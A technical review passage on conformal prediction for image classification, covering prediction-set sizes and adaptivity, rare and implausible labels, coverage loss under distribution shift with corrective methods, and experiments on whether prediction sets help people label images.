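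In the same experiments, set size also depended heavily on the target and the classifier. Raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the size of ResNet-152's RAPS sets from 2.11 labels to 4.40. ResNet-18, a smaller network with 69.8% accuracy, needed 4.43 labels even at 90%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs, ResNet-152's accuracy fell to 67%, and its RAPS sets grew to 5.69 labels after recalibration on photographs from that collection.

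These figures are from 2020, and APS looks less wasteful in newer results. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 1.60 labels for APS and 1.77 for RAPS on ImageNet at 90%, using a ResNet-50. The 2020 figures for a ResNet-50 were 12.3 and 2.57. Comparisons within one paper are safer, because two papers that both use a ResNet-50 may have trained it differently or used different settings. Boman warns that set sizes from different papers are usually not comparable unless the model can be reproduced exactly.

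Akhavan Attar and colleagues try to improve all these scores with information that softmax discards. Raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 give the same softmax scores as 14, 12 and 10, because only the differences count. The overall level may still be informative, since images like those in the training data tend to produce higher raw outputs. The researchers measure the level as

log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

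which is 4.1 in the first case and 14.1 in the second, and multiply each nonconformity score by a smoothed version of this number. Familiar images then get shorter sets and unfamiliar ones longer sets. At a 90% target this made almost no difference on ImageNet. At 99%, it shortened the average RAPS set from 37.0 labels to 31.5.

*Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) introduced SAPS, a score that differs more from RAPS. It keeps only the highest softmax score and uses the ranks of the other labels, which are less noisy than the tiny softmax scores of unlikely labels.

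Boman compared SAPS with several scores based on distances. The margin score subtracts a label's raw output or softmax score from the highest one among the other labels. Another score measures how far the classifier's output for an image is from its average output for calibration images with that label. Boman averaged set size over error rates from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate, so the figures are higher than those for a 90% target alone. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average was 15.5 labels for APS, 9.9 for RAPS, 9.6 for SAPS and 8.1 for the best margin score. For a Vision Transformer, it was 11.4 labels for RAPS and 6.9 for the score based on distance to the average output. Boman used only one penalty setting for RAPS, which may not be the best one, and the ImageNet comparison measured only set size.

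### Short sets or adaptive sets

A useful set should also be adaptive, meaning larger for images that are hard to classify and smaller for easy ones. A small average size can hide a serious failure to adapt. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped 20,000 test photographs by the rank that ResNet-152 gave the true label. The table shows coverage for each group, with the average set size in brackets. The target coverage was 90%, and RAPS used a light penalty of λ = 0.01.

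| Rank of true label | Photographs | LAC | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% (1.5) | 96% (2.5) | 95% (5.2) |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81% (2.6) | 80% (6.0) | 78% (15.7) |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23% (3.0) | 70% (9.7) | 68% (31.7) |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0% (2.9) | 60% (11.6) | 63% (41.0) |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0% (2.7) | 26% (14.7) | 55% (57.8) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0% (2.4) | 0% (19.1) | 23% (96.7) |

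LAC keeps its sets short by leaving out the correct label more often on the hardest photographs. Its sets for these are no longer than its sets for moderately difficult ones, so a person can't tell from the length that a photograph is harder. APS sets grow from about 5 labels to 97 as the photographs get harder. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also notes that the plain softmax score can favour easy images, while APS tends to spread coverage more evenly.

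Grouping images by the rank of the true label is a harsh test, though, because a small set is bound to miss a label ranked seventh. People using the set also don't know that rank, but they can see the set's size, so it is more practical to check whether large and small sets are equally reliable. Size-stratified coverage does this by measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes. A method with exact conditional coverage of 90% would have 90% coverage in every size group.

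APS sets with at most one label had 88% coverage in this test, and those with more than 100 labels had 97%, so the longest sets were longer than they needed to be. A strong penalty (λ = 1) limited sets to about five labels and reversed this pattern. Sets with four to six labels had only 83% coverage, against 93% for those with at most one. With this penalty, a person would be right to take a longer list as a sign of a harder photograph, but that list would also be less likely to include the correct label.

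Angelopoulos and colleagues summarise such results by the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target. For ResNet-152, the gap was 15.6 percentage points with LAC, 6.7 with APS and 3.9 with RAPS. To reduce the gap, they gave RAPS a much weaker penalty, at most 0.002, than in the version that averaged 2.11 labels. In their tests of different settings, a penalty of 0.001 gave sets of about 7 labels. RAPS can produce very short sets or fairly adaptive ones, but with different values of λ. The wide range of set lengths in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is possible only with a score that lets sets grow.

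Size-stratified coverage can give a perfect score to a method that does not adapt to the image at all. Top-5 lists with 90% coverage would get one, because they all have the same length and so form a single group. Coverage estimates for small groups are also unreliable. With λ = 0.1, for example, only 22 of the 20,000 sets had more than ten labels. Exact conditional coverage is also not always desirable. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier could have exactly 90% coverage on every image only by returning an empty set one time in ten.

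### Rare labels

ImageNet's standard test set has the same number of photographs for every label, but in many real collections a few labels account for most of the images. A method can then reach its overall target even if its sets often miss the right answer for the rarer labels. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied this with photographs of 1,081 plant species from Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app. With the LAC score and a target of 90%, sets averaged 1.57 species, but for 421 species they contained the right answer no more than half the time. That count is rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. Many of the threatened species are among the species with few photographs, so these misses matter for conservation.

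Calibrating each species separately guarantees 90% coverage for each one, but the sets then contain 780 species on average. At this target, a species with fewer than nine calibration photographs appears in every set, because that is too few to set a threshold that could exclude it.

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that divides each label's softmax score by its share of the training images. Suppose a common species makes up 10% of those images and has a score of 0.60, while a rare one makes up 0.1% and has a score of 0.05. The ratios are 6 and 50, so the rare species enters the set first. If the probabilities were exact, this rule would give the highest possible average coverage across species, counting each equally, for a given average set length. In practice, it cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180 and lengthened the average set from 1.57 to 2.57 labels. The 90%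 guarantee across all photographs still holds. The designer can also give chosen species extra weight, which improved coverage for 33 at-risk plants with only slightly longer sets.

Another of their methods mixes the separate thresholds with the shared one. With 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6, probably because even a tiny minimum softmax score excludes most rare species from most sets. This method guarantees only 80% coverage when the target is 90%, although the coverage they observed was close to 90%.

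### Implausible labels

Coverage depends only on whether the set contains the true label, so the other labels in the set can be absurd. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, tested how sensible whole sets were. Four experts each assigned one label to 438 test images, which were small sections of cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The options were normal cells, low-grade lesions, high-grade lesions and artefacts. The researchers compared the labels the experts had used for each image with the sets that LAC, APS and RAPS produced on three classifiers.

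The two matched exactly for only about a third of the images. With a 95% target, RAPS sets contained the experts' majority label for 97% or 98% of images, but averaged 2.2 to 2.5 of the four possible labels. On average, roughly a third of the labels in a set were ones no expert had chosen. LAC sets were smaller and had fewer of these labels, but left out more of the labels that experts had chosen. At an 80% target, LAC sets averaged 0.92 to 0.95 labels, so at least one in twenty was empty.

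Exactly matching the experts' labels is a demanding standard, because the conformal guarantee concerns one recorded label, not the range of expert opinion. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, so a fifth expert would probably have added labels to many of the comparison sets. The extra labels in the prediction sets are still a problem. Hagos and colleagues worry that users who know the true label is usually in the set will take the other labels seriously too, even though high coverage gives them no reason to.

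### Broader categories instead of long lists

When a set has many similar labels, such as a dozen breeds of terrier, one broader category could replace them. den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, build such sets from the WordNet hierarchy. They add up the softmax scores of all the labels under each category, so "terrier" gets the sum for its breeds. They then consider several ways of dividing the 1,000 labels into categories and single labels, form a prediction set from each, and choose the one with the lowest cost:

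number of entries + β · number of ImageNet labels those entries include.

A small β favours a few broad entries, and a large β favours specific ones.

Choosing the best-looking set for each image can break the guarantee, because the chosen division may be one that misses the true label. To prevent this, the researchers take each calibration image's worst nonconformity score across all the divisions and compute one threshold from those scores. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, coverage was 98.8% with this correction and 93.2% without it.

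Ordinary sets at this target averaged 11.04 labels, and the hierarchical ones averaged 3.73 entries. Those entries stood for about 86 labels, so the hierarchical lists were quicker to read but ruled out much less. Which kind of set has the lower average penalty depends on β. It was 0.04 here, which penalized one extra entry as much as 25 extra labels. With β at 0.1, the same hierarchical sets would have had a slightly higher average penalty than the ordinary ones.

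In a small preference study, annotators chose the hierarchical set for 71% of the ImageNet cases. Den Hengst and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were the researchers themselves and could tell which method had produced each set. A broad entry such as "terrier" is enough for someone who only needs to know that the animal is a terrier, but someone who must name the breed still has to search through the category.

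## What happens to the guarantee on out-of-distribution images?

The coverage guarantee does not apply to the distorted photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, because these are not exchangeable with the undistorted photographs used for calibration. With a target of 95%, coverage fell to 91% for one kind of blur and to 72% for another.

### Where the proof breaks

In the worked example with nine calibration photographs, the threshold was 0.70 and the coverage 80%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the proof that isolates the step that needs exchangeability. The ten nonconformity scores can be pictured on ten unmarked slips of paper, nine from the calibration photographs and one from the new photograph's true label. If the photographs are exchangeable, each slip has the same 1 in 10 chance of being the new one, and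 the 80% coverage follows by counting slips.

The guarantee assumes that each nonconformity score is equally likely to belong to the new photograph. This assumption fails for a blurred photograph because classifiers tend to give its true label a low softmax score, which makes the highest nonconformity score more likely than the others to be the new one. If half of the true labels of blurred photographs score above the 0.70 threshold, coverage on those photographs is 50%, and nobody could work this out from the nine sharp photographs used for calibration.

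Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that any change in the data affects coverage only through these scores. Coverage can also rise above the target. If a designer calibrated on blurred photographs and then applied the threshold to sharp ones, the sets would be larger than necessary and would contain the true label more often than the target rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, without further assumptions, no one can know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

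### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. In an earlier example, sets contained the true label for 95% of easy photographs and 45% of hard ones, and overall coverage was 90% because only a tenth of the photographs were hard. If half of the new photographs are hard, coverage falls to 70%. Zhang and colleagues also class their blur, snow and frost distortions as covariate shift, since these change the pixels but not the label. Their case is more extreme because the calibration set had essentially no photographs of that kind.

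Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, while the images of each label look the same as before. Suppose people start using a plant identification app in a nature reserve full of rare species. If the app's sets often miss those species, coverage falls. Calibrating each species separately prevents this, because a 90% guarantee that holds within every species also holds for any mixture of them. However, the sets can become extremely long. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes an alternative that weights the calibration examples by how much more or less common their labels have become. The designer then has to know or estimate the new frequencies.

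Some images show something that is not on the list of labels. A portrait of a nurse, for example, has no correct label in ImageNet's benchmark, so even a set with all 1,000 labels would not contain the truth. If a tenth of incoming photographs are like this, and the sets contain the true label for 95% of the rest, overall coverage is 85.5%. Changing the threshold cannot fix this for such images, so the system would need a way to report that none of its labels fit.

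### Coverage under blur, snow and frost

Zhang and colleagues measured coverage on 25,000 photographs not used for calibration, then distorted those photographs and measured it again. They tried 15 kinds of distortion, chose five that sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, and applied them at maximum severity. The table gives the results for these five. A photograph counts as hard if the classifier gave the true label a softmax score below about 0.49.

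| Photographs | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 coverage | RAPS coverage | Median set size, easy | Median set size, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 82% | 98% | 96% | 1 | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% | 2 | 59 |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% | 1 | 41 |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% | 2 | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% | 2 | 44 |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% | 2 | 63 |

Some of the other distortions barely changed coverage, which stayed at 95% for brightness and contrast changes and was 94% for fog and JPEG compression. Coverage was lower for three kinds of random noise (89%), motion blur (88%) and elastic warping of the image (84%).

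Coverage fell much less for the RAPS sets than for the Top-10 lists. On undistorted photographs, Top-10 coverage was 2 points higher than RAPS coverage, but under glass blur it was 17 points lower. Part of this difference comes from length, since a fixed list of sixty labels would also have included the true label more often than a list of ten. RAPS sets have the advantage of growing only where the classifier is unsure, while staying at one or two labels for most easy photographs.

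Average coverage over the five distortions was about 80%, but it was about 95% on the 40 distorted photographs that Zhang and colleagues selected for their participants. Their experiment therefore tested people with lists that were more reliable than typical lists for such images.

### Why some sets grow and others do not

Leaving aside the penalty and the random tie-break, RAPS adds labels from the highest softmax score down until the scores sum to a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a classifier is so unsure about a blurred squirrel that it divides its scores evenly among forty labels. Each label gets 0.025, so 38 of them enter the set, and the true label is probably included even if the classifier ranks it thirtieth. Flatter scores therefore produce a larger set, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy.

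LAC lacks this protection, because when the model spreads its scores over many labels, they may all fall below the fixed cut-off. Correia and Louizos used the LAC score on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. With a coverage target of 90%, average coverage was 79% at the mildest level and 30% at the most severe, while the sets grew only from 2.7 labels to 3.3.

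The score alone does not explain the gap between 30% here and roughly 80% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the two experiments also used different classifiers, targets and mixtures of damage. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) offers a more informative comparison because it tests LAC, APS and RAPS within one study, on 17 large pre-trained vision models. Under shift, APS preserved coverage best but produced larger sets.

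Longer sets help only if the classifier is unsure. If it gives "teapot" a softmax score of 0.98 for a blurred squirrel, RAPS may show the person only "teapot", without the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. On undistorted photographs, 13,967 sets had one label, and 539 of these (4%) were for hard photographs. A one-label set for a hard photograph is almost certainly wrong, because the classifier must have put most of its confidence in a label other than the right one. By this estimate, one-label sets were wrong for 993 of 3,889 photographs with frost (26%) and 516 of 2,541 with glass blur (20%).

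People have most reason to trust one-label sets, but under frost about a quarter of these sets were wrong. Longer sets also missed the true label. Under glass blur, the sets missed it for about 7,000 of the 25,000 photographs, and only around 500 of those misses were in one-label sets.

### Newer classifiers

Better classifiers should lose less coverage, because they rank the true label higher. Fillioux and colleagues found some support for this. Under shift, prediction sets from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, deteriorated less than those from convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters over the image. But they tested on shifted images such as sketches and newly collected photographs, which differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs in other ways than heavily blurred images do.

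Recent conformal experiments on damaged images often use older classifiers. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), which tests a method for restoring coverage on ImageNet-C, uses a ResNet-50, as Correia and Louizos did. The method reached the coverage target, but only with very large sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs from ImageNet's validation set and tested on damaged versions of the other 49,000. With a target of 90%, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction fell steadily as noise, motion blur or fog became more severe. Coverage loss therefore remains a problem, but these experiments do not establish how much coverage the strongest classifiers of 2026 would lose.

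### Weighting the calibration images

If the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, the designer can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues use the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) says how common an input like x is in the calibration data and q(x) how common it is among the new inputs. Calibration example i then counts for a share of

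w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The new input's share, whose numerator is w(x), is assigned to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration examples scoring at or below it have shares that sum to at least 1 − α. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule. Under covariate shift, it restores the guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage if the density ratio is correct.

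Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs are easy and 100 are hard, but half of the new photographs are hard. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for an easy photograph and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard one, so each hard photograph counts nine times as much. The threshold rises until the weighted coverage reaches the target. It also becomes less stable, because it now depends heavily on 100 photographs. A common rule of thumb measures this by the effective sample size,

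(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 360 in this example.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. After they artificially shifted the inputs, ordinary conformal intervals covered the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

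The true ratio is usually unknown, so they also estimated it by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new inputs, which requires no labels for the new inputs. If this classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Average coverage with these weights was 91.0%.

The method also requires that every kind of new input could have appeared in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer weighting method, relies on the same theorem and assumption. Heavily blurred photographs come close to violating this assumption when the calibration photographs are sharp, because sharp photographs almost never look like blurred ones. A classifier could then tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, giving new inputs a p̂ near 1 and an enormous weight. To avoid infinite weights, Tibshirani and colleagues limited some of their p̂ estimates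 to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even with those limits, if 1,000 sharp calibration photographs had a p̂ of 0.01 and a new blurred one had 0.99, the new photograph would have about 91% of the total weight, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every label.

In Correia and Louizos's experiment, estimated density ratios left coverage too low. The table compares several ways of setting the threshold on ImageNet-C, with the average set size in brackets. "Unlabelled-image weights" are one version of the method that Correia and Louizos propose.

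| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated density ratios | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Unlabelled-image weights | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) |
| Ideal threshold | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) |

A classifier scores every label, so the true label's score is always among the scores for a new image, even if nobody knows which one it is. Correia and Louizos use this to approximate the distribution of the true labels' scores in two ways. The optimistic version draws a label for each image according to the classifier's probabilities, and the pessimistic version draws one at random. Their method then picks calibration weights that minimise an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all possible targets. Its coverage exceeded the 90% target at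 severity 1, and they recommend first checking whether there is a shift, because the ordinary threshold may do better when there is little or none.

The last row shows roughly what a designer could achieve with labelled examples of the damaged images. With the right threshold, coverage is close to 90%, but at the highest severity the average set contains 339 labels, about a third of the total, which a person would have to search to label one photograph. Weighting cannot shorten these sets without losing coverage, because it does not change how the classifier ranks the labels.

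At lower severities, calibrating on damaged images is more practical, and it takes little work when the damage is artificial. A designer who expects blur can blur the labelled calibration photographs and keep their labels. This restores the guarantee if the real blur resembles the artificial blur, but it is often hard to know whether it does.

### Bounding the loss

Barber and colleagues ask how much coverage the designer can lose without knowing what the shift is. Their bound is

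P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(R(Z), R(Z^i)).

Z is the sequence of the n calibration examples and the new example, and Z^i is the same sequence with the new example and calibration example i swapped. R maps each sequence to its nonconformity scores. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The designer chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, and w̃_i is that weight divided by (w_1 + … + w_n + 1).

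If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them makes no difference, so every distance is 0 and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. With all weights set to 1, the bound applies to ordinary conformal prediction. If every distance were 0.03, sets with a 95% target would still have at least 92% coverage.

Unequal weights are useful when the data drift gradually. Suppose a wildlife camera's lens slowly gets dirtier. The latest calibration photograph could have a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, so that old photographs taken through a clean lens hardly count. Smaller weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples and tend to produce larger sets. If all the weights are zero, no coverage is lost, but every set contains every label.

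These weights must be fixed in advance, whereas density-ratio weights depend on the inputs. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights keep the full guarantee, but density-ratio weights that wrongly assume a shift do not.

The bound is informative only when the distances are small. Coverage under glass blur was 24 percentage points lower than on undistorted photographs, so the distance between the two distributions of scores was at least 0.24. The designer could find this out only by labelling blurred photographs. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds, based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They would still be uninformative for glass blur, because the difference in coverage at a fixed threshold is one such gap, which makes this distance at least 0.24 too.

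### Adjusting the error rate as labels arrive

When images arrive one after another and someone later learns each true label, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate α_t, which they update after each prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target error rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which tends to make the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.00025. One miss therefore cancels out nineteen hits, which is the ratio of misses to hits at a 5% error rate. If the working rate falls below zero, the next set contains every label.

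This rule has a guarantee that assumes nothing about how the data change. After T predictions, the difference between the observed error rate and α is at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the same numbers and a starting rate of 0.05, the bound is 191/T. This ensures only that at most about 24% of the sets have missed the true label after 1,000 images, and at most about 7% after 10,000.

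The guarantee also concerns only the long-run average. A system could satisfy it by alternating between sets that contain every label and sets that are much too small. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can cause such swings, while a small one makes the method slow to react. Apart from this bound, much of the original theory assumes that the prediction model and the reference distribution of scores stay fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, criticises both assumptions because under shift the designer should update the model and the distribution with recent data.

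Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock market volatility, where the true value is known soon after each prediction. For four stocks on which the ordinary method clearly failed, the adaptive version kept coverage close to 90%, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers have since applied online methods to images. *Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025), for example, uses a stream of small images in batches that switch between undamaged and severely damaged.

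In a labelling project, the true labels are missing. Experts could check a random sample of the images and the system could update after each check, but it would then react more slowly to a sudden change. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, note that repairing the guarantee requires a density ratio, known label frequencies or feedback on the true labels. They had none of these for their damaged images, so they treated the experiment on those images as a stress test and made no claim about coverage.

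### Preparing for a limited worst case

Another option is to raise the threshold enough to cover every shift up to a chosen size. Adversarially robust sets do this for small changes to the pixels, including those an attacker designs to fool the classifier. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for local and global perturbations of the data.

The designer of a robust method has to choose in advance how large a shift to allow for. In the ImageNet-C experiment of *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, robust methods kept coverage higher than ordinary split conformal prediction, but the damage to the images eventually exceeded what the methods allowed for. Allowing for larger shifts would have protected coverage under more severe damage but made the sets larger, even for undamaged photographs.

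### Flagging unusual images

A system can also warn the person that an image looks unlike the calibration data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do this with the same kind of ranking that produces prediction sets. They start with a score ŝ(x) that is low for unusual inputs and does not use a label. For an image classifier, the overall level of the raw outputs could serve as one. The conformal p-value of a new image is

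(1 + number of calibration images that score no higher than the new one) / (n + 1).

If only 4 of 999 calibration images score as low as the new image, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. A system that flags images with p-values of 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly flag, on average, at most 5% of in-distribution images.

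The guarantee does not cover how many unusual images the system catches. That depends on the score, and a poor one could miss nearly all the blurred photographs while still meeting the 5% limit on false alarms. The p-value is also not the probability that an image is ordinary. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are blurred. Flagging at the 5% level could produce 495 false alarms among the other 9,900, so even if the system caught every blurred photograph, 83% of its flags would be wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, still controls the expected share of flags that are false when it uses conformal p-values.

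Like marginal coverage, the 5% limit holds on average over calibration sets, so it can be exceeded with a particular one. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but tests that use them may detect fewer outliers.

When testing whether a batch contains any outliers, the p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration images. Fisher's combination test, a common way to pool p-values, assumes independence. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a Fisher test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time. Adjusting the test's cut-off corrects this.

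Even when an image is correctly flagged as out-of-distribution, the person cannot tell from the flag whether the prediction set is wrong. Brightened photographs may look unlike anything in the calibration set, yet RAPS coverage on them was still 95%. Conversely, a well-lit portrait of a nurse might look ordinary enough not to be flagged, although none of the 1,000 labels is correct.

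## Do prediction sets help people when inputs come from the expected distribution?

The coverage guarantee holds for in-distribution inputs, but seeing the sets may not help people choose better. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with three tasks. On all three, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three labels or with no help. Other experiments had more mixed results. In a smaller one, prediction sets raised people's trust in the model but not their accuracy, and in a later one, they helped people label photographs of some age groups more than others.

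### Three tasks and three displays

One task used ObjectNet, a dataset of common objects photographed from deliberately awkward viewpoints. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds to make the task harder. In another task, participants read Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset and chose the emotion each one expressed. In the last task, they read Wikipedia sentences from the Few-NERD dataset and chose what kind of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as a politician or a sports team.

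| Task | Labels to choose from | Model's top label correct | Top-3 coverage | RAPS coverage | Average RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| GoEmotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Few-NERD | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three highest-scoring labels (Top-3) and 50 saw a RAPS set. Nobody took part in more than one group. After 20 practice examples, participants labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts. They saw the right answer after each response and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could choose any label on the full list, whereas some other experiments only let people choose from the set.

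The screens also showed the coverage. On ObjectNet, the suggested labels came after the words "There is a 94% probability the answer is one of". This caption wrongly presents the average rate as the probability for each set, whether the set has one label or four.

ObjectNet photographs count as in-distribution in this task because the researchers calibrated on 2,000 of them and drew the test photographs from 2,620 others. This is true even though ObjectNet photographs look unlike the ordinary ones that most image classifiers learn from, and CLIP, the classifier used here, had no specific training on them. Coverage on the test photographs was 94.1%, close to the target of 93.5%.

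### Why the coverage had to match

If the RAPS sets had contained the true label more often than the Top-3 lists, that alone could have made people more accurate. To rule this out, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the Top-3 lists missed the true label on the calibration set and used that rate as the accepted error rate α for RAPS. On ObjectNet, for example, the Top-3 lists missed the true label 6.5% of the time, so the RAPS sets were set to contain it 93.5% of the time.

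The RAPS sets and Top-3 lists had matched coverage, but the RAPS sets were shorter on average and their length varied with the model's uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to both differences, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Doing so would require another group whose sets varied in length but averaged three labels.

RAPS and Top-3 coverage did not match exactly on the test data. On GoEmotions, RAPS coverage was 2.6 percentage points lower. This gap put RAPS at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain why people did better with RAPS.

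The displays also hid the model's ranking and softmax scores, so people could not tell which label in a Top-3 list the model preferred, though they could when a RAPS set had only one label. People might have done better with a Top-3 list sorted by confidence. The experiment had no Top-1 group. Its results favour RAPS sets over unsorted lists of three, a weaker baseline than the sorted lists that Zhang and colleagues used.

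### Accuracy and speed

On GoEmotions, people chose the right emotion 59.1% of the time with RAPS sets and 55.4% with Top-3 lists. The reported effect sizes imply that people without help were right roughly half the time. On ObjectNet, the groups with help scored between about 85% and 89%.

The table gives the comparisons from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays made people equally accurate. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

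| Comparison of accuracy | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 over no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| RAPS over no help | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.000000005, d = 1.0 | p = 0.00000003, d = 1.0 |
| RAPS over Top-3 | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |

The tests were one-sided because the researchers expected RAPS to do better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, but all three comparisons of RAPS with Top-3 would stay below the usual limit of 0.05. The GoEmotions result is the weakest, but RAPS did better on all three unrelated tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. Cresswell and colleagues registered their plan in advance and departed from it in two ways. They used a simpler statistical test, and they replaced one dataset after finding that many of its texts were not in English.

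Prediction sets did not consistently save time. A short list narrows the choice, but it also gives people more to read. The RAPS group was the fastest on two tasks, but its lead was statistically significant only on Few-NERD (d = 0.9 against both other groups). On GoEmotions, people without help were fastest.

### One-label sets

In a follow-up on GoEmotions, 50 new participants saw sets from a less well-tuned version of RAPS. These sets had the same coverage target but averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the shorter sets. The 2.2-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8 points, so this result alone does not prove that longer sets reduce accuracy.

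For sets of any given size, people were about equally accurate with both versions, but the less well-tuned version produced fewer one-label sets, on which people were most accurate. In the main experiment too, RAPS had its largest advantage over the other displays on examples with one-label sets. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance and did not claim statistical significance for them.

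People without help also did worse on the examples for which the model produced longer sets, so the same examples tended to be hard for both people and models. Someone could therefore use set length to decide where to spend more time. However, the sets also helped least on the examples that people found hardest.

A second follow-up replaced the ObjectNet classifier with a smaller version of CLIP, whose top label was right for 61.1% of photographs, down from 83.3%. The researchers again matched the coverage of the two displays, this time at a target of about 80%. RAPS's advantage over Top-3 shrank. RAPS produces more one-label sets when the model is better, while Top-3 always shows three labels.

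Participants with RAPS sets gave the wrong answer for 41% of GoEmotions comments but chose a label outside the set for only 8%, so at least about four-fifths of their remaining errors were wrong labels from the set. The sets contained the true label for 92% of comments, so in most of these cases the set also included the right label. Higher coverage would have done little to prevent such errors.

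### People, models and adoption rates

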